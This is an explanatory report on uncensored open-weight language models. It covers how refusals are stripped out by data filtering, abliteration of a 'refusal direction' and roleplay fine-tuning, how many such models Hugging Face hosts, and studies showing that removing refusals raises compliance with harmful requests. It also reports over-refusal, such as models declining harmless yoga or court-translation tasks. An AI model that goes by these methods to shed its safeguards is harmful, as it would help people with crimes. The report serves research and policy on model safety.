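# What uncensored versions of open AI models change: refusals, abilities and help with hazardous tasks

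## What is an uncensored model, and what could removing refusals change?

An uncensored model is a version of a publicly downloadable language model that someone has altered so that it refuses fewer requests. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text piece by piece using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Most developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. When a developer publishes a model, other people can undo part of that training and share the result. Hobbyists and small companies have done so since at least 2023, often because they want to write fiction, play characters or produce adult material without refusals. The same alteration can make a model answer questions about weapons or malicious software. How much practical help it gives also depends on its abilities, since a model can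 agree to a task and do it badly.

### Open weights, safety training and refusal

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The company behind a closed model, such as the ones that power ChatGPT or Claude, keeps the weights and lets the public use the model through a website or a paid connection. The company can see what people ask, and can change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers and, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out, cannot recall the file.

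Refusals come from training. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and then trains it further on examples of instructions and good replies, which is called fine-tuning. Many developers then train the model on human judgments about which of several answers is better. Some of the preferred answers are refusals, so the model learns to decline certain requests, along with stock phrases for doing so.

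Early community models often learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that their makers trained them on ChatGPT's replies, including its refusals. In one of Hartford's examples, a word puzzle, the user plays a spy who wants to hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. The recorded reply declines to assist with espionage. This is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and a model trained on enough such replies will produce more of them. Hartford also complained that cautious models will not describe some of the things novelists' villains do.

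People can also get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to trick the model into answering. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models on the hosting site Hugging Face, distinguishes jailbreaks from uncensored models. The distinction matters because a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and has to be repeated in every conversation, while an uncensored model and all its copies keep the change permanently.

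"Uncensored" is a matter of degree. According to the publisher's notes for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, no model is "truly uncensored", because the base model has leanings of its own, and this version is only meant to be more compliant than the original. The same notes include a warning that an uncensored model has no guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Researchers also define the term differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts any model without proper safeguards, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had any moderation to remove. In the narrower sense, an uncensored model is one that someone has altered to refuse less, and only this sense raises the question of what the alteration did.

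### Three kinds of community model

Filtering the training data is the oldest approach. The best-known early case is Eric Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, from 2023 (13B stands for 13 billion weights). Hartford took the examples used to train an existing chat model, removed the refusals and the answers he judged biased, and trained a model on the rest in the same way as the original. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but bias is a judgment call, so a filtered dataset can differ from its original in more than refusals. Lin and colleagues distinguish this practice from training a model on harmful material to make it better at producing such material. Adding harmful examples might introduce new knowledge into a dataset, but deleting refusals does not.

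Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", edits a model's weights directly instead of retraining it. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a request, and researchers can treat a consistent difference between the lists for two kinds of request as a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models. In each model they found one direction on which refusal largely depended. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by changing the weights so that the model no longer produces activity along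 that direction.

Later papers disagree about whether one direction is enough. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that whole families of directions can each control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found different directions for different sorts of refusal, such as declining a harmful request and declining one too vague to answer. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more of everything, but suppressing the safety direction left many of the non-safety refusals in place. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B seems even harder to edit, because the only direction that removed most of its refusals also made its output incoherent, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Young (2026),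 reviewing this literature in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls the evidence mixed. Young also cautions, plausibly, that even if a model represents refusal along many directions, an editor may not have to suppress them all. Abliteration is now best thought of as a family of edits, some of which don't look for directions at all.

Some publishers call their edited releases "derestricted". One example is ArliAI's *GLM-4.6-Derestricted-v3*, an edited version of a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. ArliAI writes that ordinary abliteration often damages a model's reasoning, and that its own gentler edit removes refusals while keeping the original's performance. A derestricted model is therefore an abliterated model that its publisher claims has kept its quality, and the label alone is not evidence that it has.

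Makers of roleplay and adult fine-tunes instead want a certain style or subject matter. Fewer refusals may or may not come with it, so a roleplay label is a poor guide to how often a model refuses. *M3.2-24B-Loki-V1.3*, by Steelskull, Tarek07 and Darkhn, describes training on 370 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text curated for roleplay and built around established fictional worlds. Featherless' *MN-12b-Rosier-v1* (2024) describes a story-writing model whose training data included literary and adult fiction. *findesiecle-12b* was trained without explicit material and was meant to write economical literary prose, yet its maker still calls it "technically uncensored". Roleplay training can also strengthen refusals. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) found that such training made its models better at refusing risky dialogue.

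Many releases mix these methods. For *Luna-SRSA-Uncensored*, the publisher beyoru took a roleplay fine-tune and then removed refusals with a weight edit. The maker of *SmolLM2-135M-Heretic-RP* started with a small model whose refusals had already been removed, then added roleplay training. Developers also merge models by combining the weights of several into one, so a release can reflect both a filtered dataset used to train one model and an edit made to another. This makes the cause of any change hard to trace. If a merged model writes better dialogue and worse code than some original, the cause could be the edit, the roleplay training, or the merging. Surveys that find models by keyword have the same difficulty separating these methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used both "roleplay" and "abliterated" as search terms, so its search also picks up models whose makers may never have tried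 to remove refusals.

### Willingness, capability and uplift

Suppose a school uses an open-weight model as a chemistry tutor. A student asks why fat and lye turn into soap. The model is able to explain it, but because lye is corrosive, it replies that it cannot discuss dangerous substances. Someone then edits the model to remove its refusals, and the student gets a correct explanation.

The edit changed the tutor's willingness, which is how often a model attempts a request, measured as its compliance rate. It need not have changed the tutor's capability, which is how well a model performs a task when it attempts it. Uplift concerns the student, and is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best alternative. A student with no other source may gain a lot from the edited tutor, but one with the textbook open at the right page gains almost nothing. If the edited tutor explains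 soap fluently but gets the reaction wrong, its willingness has gone up and the uplift is zero or negative.

The Combating Terrorism Center's article relates the three in much the same way. A model's capability limits how much help it could give, and its safeguards and disposition determine how much of that help it gives. The article measures uplift against what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. That is a reasonable baseline, but a second one might be useful, since someone who cannot get an uncensored model may still have an ordinary chatbot that answers part of the question.

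Evaluators measure a model's refusal rate, which is the share of requests it declines, and its score on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. The invented figures below show the tutor's results on 100 harmless chemistry questions before the edit and in two possible outcomes after it.

| | Declined | Attempted | Correct | Refusal rate | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all 100 |
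| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tutor | 60 | 40 | 32 | 60% | 80% | 32% |
| Edited, ability unchanged | 5 | 95 | 76 | 5% | 80% | 76% |
| Edited, ability damaged | 5 | 95 | 57 | 5% | 60% | 57% |

The refusal rate falls from 60% to 5%. This is a drop of 55 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or about 92% of the original rate. A headline that confuses the two figures will mislead readers.

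The tutor in the last row is worse at chemistry than the original, yet its score on all 100 questions rises from 32% to 57% because the marking scheme counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the edit had made the model more capable.

One weakness of refusal rates is that they depend on what researchers count as a refusal. A simple method is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this method, but because it doesn't measure whether a response is coherent or harmful, they added a second score from a judge model, a language model that labels responses. The Combating Terrorism Center's article describes "hedged compliance", in which a model warns that a request is dangerous and then supplies the content anyway. A phrase search may count that as a refusal. It can also overcount compliance. Young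 notes that an edited model may avoid the stock phrases without doing what the user asked, or may comply with something useless.

### Exposed ability or altered ability

There are two hypotheses about how removing refusals affects a model's capabilities. The first is that removal only exposes abilities the model already had. For example, a chemistry tutor model that refused a question about soap could already have answered it, and the edit just removed the refusal. The second is that removal also changes the abilities themselves, so the edited tutor could be somewhat better or worse at chemistry.

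The case for exposure starts with the fact that the method of Arditi and colleagues uses harmful requests but no harmful answers, so it has no obvious way to teach a model a fact or skill it lacked. Data filtering, likewise, only removes examples. Sellers also favor this hypothesis. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a start-up called Abliteration says of its edited model that "everything else is left alone" and that the original's reasoning and coding carry over unchanged.

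Removing refusals may alter a model's other abilities, because people know little about what the edit removes. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their direction remains unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". If so, suppressing it might affect any task where doing the job well includes noticing danger, such as tutoring chemistry. A clumsy edit can also damage the model. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison of edited versions of one Google model, found that some had lost reasoning ability and others did better than the original on a mathematics test.

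Some users expect uncensored models to be better. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quotes one who holds that "uncensored allows for better reasoning", because they believe blocking sexual content makes a model worse in general. ArliAI suggests that its edit may improve reasoning, which would change the model's abilities, and that users may find knowledge the original "does not initially expose", which the model would already have had. These claims come from people who like or supply uncensored models, so they are useful mainly as predictions to test.

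Both hypotheses can be partly true of the same model, and their plausibility depends on how the model was altered. Exposure is a reasonable first guess for a small edit to the weights, but a poor one for a model that has also been trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of fiction, because that much training can change what a model does well whether or not it changes what the model refuses. For hazardous tasks, which hypothesis is true affects who could measure the danger, and when. If removing refusals only exposes existing ability, a developer can measure the worst case before release by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without refusing. If it also changes ability, that test could overestimate or underestimate the danger, and someone would have to test the altered models directly.

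## Who makes, hosts and uses uncensored models?

Three studies have tried to list uncensored models by searching Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories, which are folders that usually hold one model each. Lin and colleagues began with 17,104 candidates and judged 11,598 of them uncensored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models. The studies counted different things, so their totals are not directly comparable.

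### Why the counts differ

| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data up to | 2025 | July 2025 | early March 2026 |
| Search results | not stated | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Kept after sorting | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies among those kept | over half, judging by file format | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | not separated | 2,951 | 4,196, of which 3,471 are originals |

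Compressed copies explain most of the gap between the two counts. After someone publishes an altered model, other people often post compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found about 2.4 of these for every original. Excluding compressed copies reduces Lin and colleagues' total to about 2,950, which is fairly close to the 10a Labs figure. The two figures are this close partly by chance, since 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024.

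The studies also use different criteria for which models count as uncensored. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", and kept doubtful cases. Lin and colleagues added terms such as "NSFW" (not safe for work, meaning sexual or otherwise explicit) and the names of 41 mainstream models. They then trained a classifier to judge each model partly by the models and datasets it was built from. This method can identify a model whose description never mentions refusals but lists a training set full of harmful material. It also includes models that nobody altered. The oldest entries date from March 2022, months before ChatGPT, when there was little refusal training to remove. The classifier also mislabeled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which does have safety training, as uncensored, an error Lin and colleagues attribute to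 the disclaimers that many ordinary models carry.

10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results, and it discarded 30% of them as irrelevant. Nobody compared its decisions with human ones, so its error rate is unknown. All three studies miss models that people alter and keep to themselves, and depend heavily on what makers choose to write about their work.

Hugging Face probably held a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, and two or three times as many copies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed almost 3.2 million models of every kind that October, so the tagged ones were about 0.2% of the total.

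### Who makes them

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for just over half of the compressed copies. Only 24% of the makers also post copies, so most of the people who spread uncensored models did not alter them.

Altering a model used to take some knowledge of how it works inside. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. At the later rate, the total number of originals would roughly double by the end of 2026.

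The most common way to make uncensored models also changed. Lin and colleagues, whose data end in July 2025, found 1,620 models that makers had trained on uncensored data and 548 abliterated ones. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods, according to NCITE, a US government-supported research consortium cited by NPR. The exposure hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a typical recent model than for a typical older one.

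Many of these models are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a good laptop. But makers also alter much stronger models. Stokel-Walker lists uncensored versions of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1.

### What people use them for

Private use is hard to observe, and download counts are an imperfect measure of it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and one person may download the same model again for each new machine. Some repositories also hide their download counts.

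Researchers have looked instead at how makers describe their models and at the applications that developers build on them. The results depend heavily on where they looked. The table shows shares of each group, and an item can fall into several rows of the first two columns.

| Stated purpose | Models on Hugging Face (Lin and colleagues) | Web services (Lin and colleagues) | GitHub applications (10a Labs) |
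| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number examined | 11,598 | 52 | 1,643 |
| General uncensored text or chat | 44% | 29% | 37% |
| Adult roleplay | 30% | 71% | 5% |
| Adult storytelling | 20% | 15% | 1% |
| Hacking or security | 4% | 19% | 16% |

Lin and colleagues labelled the models by searching their descriptions for keywords, and the labels were 93% accurate in a manual check of 100 models. The labels record what makers advertise, which may differ from what users do. Three-quarters of the models are compressed copies, so a popular roleplay model can be counted many times. The figure for web services probably overstates adult roleplay, because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only adult chatbots. Even so, fiction and adult content clearly account for a large share of the supply, while models advertised for offensive security make up a small share.

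Lin and colleagues classify all these purposes, along with medical advice, as "malicious functionalities", and they treat adult roleplay as a form of cybercrime. That is much too broad, since a great deal of sexual fiction is legal, and their totals therefore can't be used to measure criminal use. Some of the roleplay is clearly abusive, though. They describe Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay service with more than 14,000 active users, where some users wrote prompts that implied sexual content about children and tried to get around the service's rules against it.

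10a Labs reports that 411 of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 25%, were "explicitly malicious". The researchers searched for code that uses, recommends or defaults to an uncensored model, and an AI classifier sorted the results in a single pass with no human check. The classifier counted an application as malicious if it was designed for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a category that could cover many things. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were something else.

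The other 75% went into a category called "ambiguous", and 10a Labs reports no harmless category. At least some developers probably didn't choose a model without safeguards deliberately, though 10a Labs argues that this choice is always deliberate. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its being available by default in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Someone who wanted a free model to summarize documents might pick a Dolphin model for convenience.

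A smaller search gave a very different result. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read GitHub repositories for a week. They found 229 applications built on uncensored models and considered most of them benign. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for adult roleplay or storytelling. 10a Labs searched more widely and its data are newer, so malicious applications may have become more common. But the choice of categories could also account for much of the difference.

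Both percentages are weak evidence about private users. Someone who downloads a model to write a horror story has no reason to publish an application, but someone who builds a hacking tool may want others to see it. The number of users per repository may also range from none to thousands. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes) in total, an average of roughly seven each, which suggests that many have a very small audience.

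The direct evidence of criminal interest consists mostly of individual cases. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Most advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a substitute for the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. Even on these forums, erotic roleplay was a common use, alongside hacking and malicious code. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also reports that a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls. These cases show that people with harmful aims try such models, but not how often this happens or whether the models helped.

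### Makers' reasons and critics' worries

Weidmann objects to a small number of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he told NPR creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He describes safety training as censorship and compares language models to search engines, which criminals can also use. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He also thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

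Other reasons are more practical. Hartford's complaints about over-refusal and about models that refuse to write fictional villains still apply to anyone writing a crime novel. Privacy is also an attraction, though it better explains why people run models at home than why they want the refusals removed, since any open-weight model on a home computer, altered or not, sends nothing to a company. Someone who wants to write sexual fiction without a company keeping a record of it has reason to want both privacy and a model without refusals.

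Critics accept security work more readily than other justifications for uncensored models. A researcher who studies malicious software may need a model to discuss it in detail, and an ordinary model may refuse. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with such research and with catching bad actors. NCITE's Samuel Hunter added that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Weidmann goes further and says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer article. Makers' descriptions of their models don't support this claim, because many of them mention roleplay.

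Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models are useful to defenders but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He admits to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries more about handing finished models to everyone else. His argument that finished models add to what people can do is strongest for those who lack the skill or patience to alter a model. Heretic weakens it somewhat by making the alteration easy. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

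Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person closer to acting on them. His concern has little to do with technical knowledge, since even a model that is bad at chemistry could encourage someone this way. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to find ways to customize models that fall between complete control by the developer and the removal of nearly every restriction.

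### Paid services

Some companies sell access to uncensored models, so customers don't have to download anything. This was still unusual in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models. The heise online article *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that the start-up Abliteration AI now earns money from its edited models, which help security teams but create new risks of misuse.

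Venice.ai shows how closely businesses and hobbyists work together. According to 10a Labs, the company sells access to 144 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also commissioned an uncensored model from Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, and offers a separate model for uncensored roleplay. Volunteers made 73 versions of the commissioned model and posted them on Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that used that model or Venice's paid API, including a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

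Most of the 52 web services that Lin and colleagues examined offered ordinary models alongside uncensored ones. Nearly half used a model whose license forbids commercial use. Muah.AI had renamed its two Dolphin models, which the researchers took as an attempt to hide their origin. These services could monitor what customers ask, so paying for an uncensored model may give less privacy than running one at home.

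### Hugging Face's rules and how it enforces them

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the wording that ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking service, recorded in May 2026 in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The first rule depends on what a model is designed for, so an uncensored model intended for fiction doesn't obviously break it, even if it would write malware on request. The second is harder to interpret, because it could cover only models built to write malware or any model that will write it on request.

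The policy also bans all sexual material involving minors and requires users to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload certain kinds of content, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas notes that the company may also act case by case against content outside the listed categories, so it could remove uncensored models. The version in force in July 2026 was dated April 10, 2025, before Heretic existed.

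Lin and colleagues say that enforcement depends largely on user reports. Of the models they studied, 1,916 (17%) carried the tag "Not-For-All-Audiences", which they seem to have misread as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged the models for breaking its policy. ConductAtlas describes the tag as a way to restrict access to models unsuitable for a general audience, so it is weak evidence that a model breaks the rules.

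In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still had other uncensored models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. A different maker's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still there, so the models' stated purpose does not seem to explain the removal. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

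Vague wording is probably not the whole problem, because Hugging Face has also been slow to act where its rules are clear. Its policy forbids nonconsensual sexual content, yet in July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics found tools on the site for "undressing" people in photographs. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of nine leading image tools would do this to a picture of a woman when given a plain instruction, and only 3% had any moderation. These findings don't show how text models behave, but Hugging Face enforces the rules for those too.

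Removing a model from Hugging Face may not make it much harder to find. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users organized to save them and uploaded thousands to Hugging Face.

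10a Labs suggests that acting against the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies would affect supply more than acting against the many original makers. That is true of the copies that exist now, but other people could take over the work, since free tools can compress models and Hugging Face offers a service for it. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites start taking abliterated models down.

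## Does removing refusals for fiction or adult content remove them for hazardous requests too?

Abliterating a model to remove refusals for fiction or adult content usually removes them for hazardous requests too. The common tools remove both kinds of refusal together, even if the user only wants help with a novel. Roleplay training also tends to weaken refusals of harmful requests, sometimes lowering the refusal rate by a few percentage points and sometimes eliminating most refusals. Few studies have tested this directly. Researchers have mostly studied abliterated models or fine-tunes they trained themselves, and nobody appears to have published a test of adult fine-tunes on hazardous requests.

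### What abliterated models agree to

The widest test of community models comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Its author gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models, and to five unmodified ones for comparison. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and the modified models with 80.0%. (*Uncensored Open-weight Models* quotes 74.1% for the modified models, but the published article gives 80.0%.)

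Compliance varied widely between individual models. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the prompts, about twice the average for its group, while the most compliant modified model, a merge, complied fully with nearly all of them. Model size made no consistent difference. GPT-5 judged whether each response complied, and its judgments matched the author's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. Partial compliance counted as compliance and gibberish did not, so the figures measure willingness to answer and are a poor guide to how useful the answers were.

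Fifteen of the 20 modified models have "abliterated" in their names, and two are WizardLM models of the kind trained on filtered data. None of the 20 has a name that identifies it as a roleplay or adult fine-tune. The 80% figure is therefore mainly evidence about abliteration.

The choice of prompts also limits what the figure means. Many test rules that apply in the European Union or China, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would consider dangerous. The study also has no category for sexual content, so it cannot show whether the models that write erotica most freely also help most freely with crime.

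The category closest to hazardous requests is "harmful instructions", where compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%. This result seems to rest on only three prompts, about illegal drugs, self-harm and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), so the exact percentage means little. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise across 20 models.

Compliance rose least for prompts that ask for biased or stereotyped content. The author suggests that people who uncensor models care less about this category. That is plausible for fine-tunes, where the maker chooses the training examples, but less so for abliteration, which suppresses a general refusal signal. The smaller rise may also reflect answers that neither refuse nor comply. For example, if a user asks why women make worse leaders, an abliterated model may reply that they don't.

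Removing refusals affects many kinds of request at once, but the effect varies by subject, even within one model family. Modified DeepSeek models complied with 80% of the prompts based on EU rules but only 50% of the general prompts, which include the three harmful instructions.

### A narrow purpose with a wide side effect

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offenses, some against children, and the models sometimes refuse to translate these passages or add unrequested warnings. This doesn't help clerks, who have to work on the rulings anyway. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the problem and tried to remove it in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*.

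The researchers picked the 100 most severe passages from a pool of 648 and turned them into 5,200 requests for a translation or summary in German, French, Italian or English. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of these requests. The researchers then abliterated the model with Heretic and ran the requests again, along with two standard tests: XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests.

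| Test | What the percentage measures | Original | Abliterated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court passages | Refusals | 6.8% | 0% |
| Court passages | Unrequested warnings | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| XSTest | Refusals of harmless questions | 3.6% | 0% |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | 14.5% | 55.5% |

The edit did what the court needed, but it also made the model almost four times as likely to comply with harmful requests unrelated to translating rulings. The court's gain was fairly small, since the original model had refused only about one in 15 requests, and those came from the most disturbing passages the researchers could find. Refusals are partly random (the same request may fail once and succeed the next time), so a change of two or three points might be due to chance, but the 41-point rise on HarmBench is far too large for chance to explain.

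Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested someone else's published abliterated version of the same Llama model, which complied with 82.5% of the HarmBench requests. The size of the side effect therefore depends on how the edit is done as well as the model, and a person who downloads a ready-made version may get a much larger change than the court did.

The researchers used court passages to judge how well the edit worked but otherwise left the tool's default settings mostly unchanged, so the edit probably targeted refusals in general. That makes the result less surprising. Most hobbyists also use a general tool for a narrow purpose, so a novelist who abliterates a model should expect a similar side effect. The study does not rule out that a narrower edit would have spared the other refusals.

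The court could also reduce refusals without changing the model's weights. A one-sentence instruction telling the model that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals in a sample of 500 requests. Another open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, refused none of the court requests even when unmodified. A different model or a sentence of context might also be enough for a crime writer.

The risk also depends on who can use the edited model. The court's version sits behind its own access controls, and the researchers did not release it, so it probably harms nobody even though it now helps with crimes. If a novelist made the same edit and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, everyone who downloaded it would get a model that also helps with crimes, whatever the novelist's purpose was.

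### The spread can be limited

An edit aimed at one subject can have a larger effect on a different one. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open-weight models to remove refusals about cybersecurity. Refusals of cybercrime requests fell by about 16 percentage points on average, but refusals of misinformation requests fell by 22. Refusals of requests about chemical and biological hazards fell by 13 points, and refusals of copyright requests by 8. The researchers suspect that some refusals are easier to remove than others.

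Hadetskyi and colleagues found one very selective change that the averages don't show. A version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 refused only 7% of cybersecurity requests, down from 100%, but still refused every request for explicit content. By contrast, public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refused at most 20% of requests in any subject the researchers tested.

A fiction writer would want a model that writes explicit scenes but still refuses to help with an attack. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. It studied how a company could relax refusals for approved professionals, such as a vaccine researcher who needs to ask about a dangerous virus. The tests covered sexual content, violence, hate, disinformation and illegal activity. The paper reports that refusals could be sharply reduced in one chosen area while those in unrelated areas stayed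 close to their original level.

They also tested expert-level questions on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused when the researchers tried to allow only the chemistry questions, using their own method and an earlier one called CAST.

| Subject of the request | Original | Chemistry allowed (PALETTE) | Chemistry allowed (CAST) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
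| Chemistry | 96.4% | 7.2% | 22.5% |
| Biology | 93.3% | 75.2% | 46.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 98.0% | 98.7% | 49.6% |
| General harmful requests | 99.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% |

CAST had the unintended effect of cutting refusals of biology and cybersecurity questions by about half. With PALETTE, most of the unintended change was in biology, the subject closest to chemistry. This suggests that changes to refusals spread more easily between similar subjects. If so, erotica and weapons chemistry should be easier to separate than chemistry and biology, though Tan and colleagues did not test that pair.

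Removing one kind of refusal therefore often removes others, but it doesn't have to. The selective results show that refusals don't all depend on exactly the same signal inside the model, which fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that different kinds of refusal have different directions. A model released for fiction could, in principle, keep its refusals about weapons. But community makers who object to safety training in general have little reason to do the extra work, and PALETTE is for companies that check their customers' credentials and keep the altered model on their own servers.

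### Models built from filtered data

A maker who filters every refusal out of the training data removes the ones about explosives along with the ones about fictional villains. A base model is then trained on data with no examples of refusing either kind of request. To keep only the refusals about explosives, the maker would have to sort them by subject, which takes more work and goes against the usual purpose of filtering.

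Few studies have tested these models on hazardous requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes only two WizardLM models among its 20, which is too few to compare filtering with abliteration.

The evidence is better for models that already refuse and are then trained further on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from Meta and Mistral on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, using versions that leave out anything related to safety. In that respect the data resembled a filtered dataset, although the researchers weren't trying to uncensor the models. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions covering hate speech, crime, unqualified medical advice and other subjects. Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset.

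The size of the rise depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, one version of the Meta model complied with 73% of the instructions and another with 82%. A test of a single fine-tune could therefore be several percentage points too high or too low.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues also had the Meta model write its own answers to the training questions and then trained it on those. Its compliance with unsafe instructions rose much less than when it was trained on answers written by people, so unfamiliar material seems to weaken refusals more than the training process itself does. This suggests that roleplay training could weaken them too, because curated fiction is probably very different from what a chat model would write by itself.

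Harmless training may suppress refusals without removing a model's ability to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers models that accept speech as well as text. After harmless training, the highest compliance rates for three models ranged from 24% to 66% on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. When the researchers added a written instruction to refuse such requests, compliance fell below 1%. A company could use such an instruction to repair a product it runs for customers, but someone running the model at home can leave it out.

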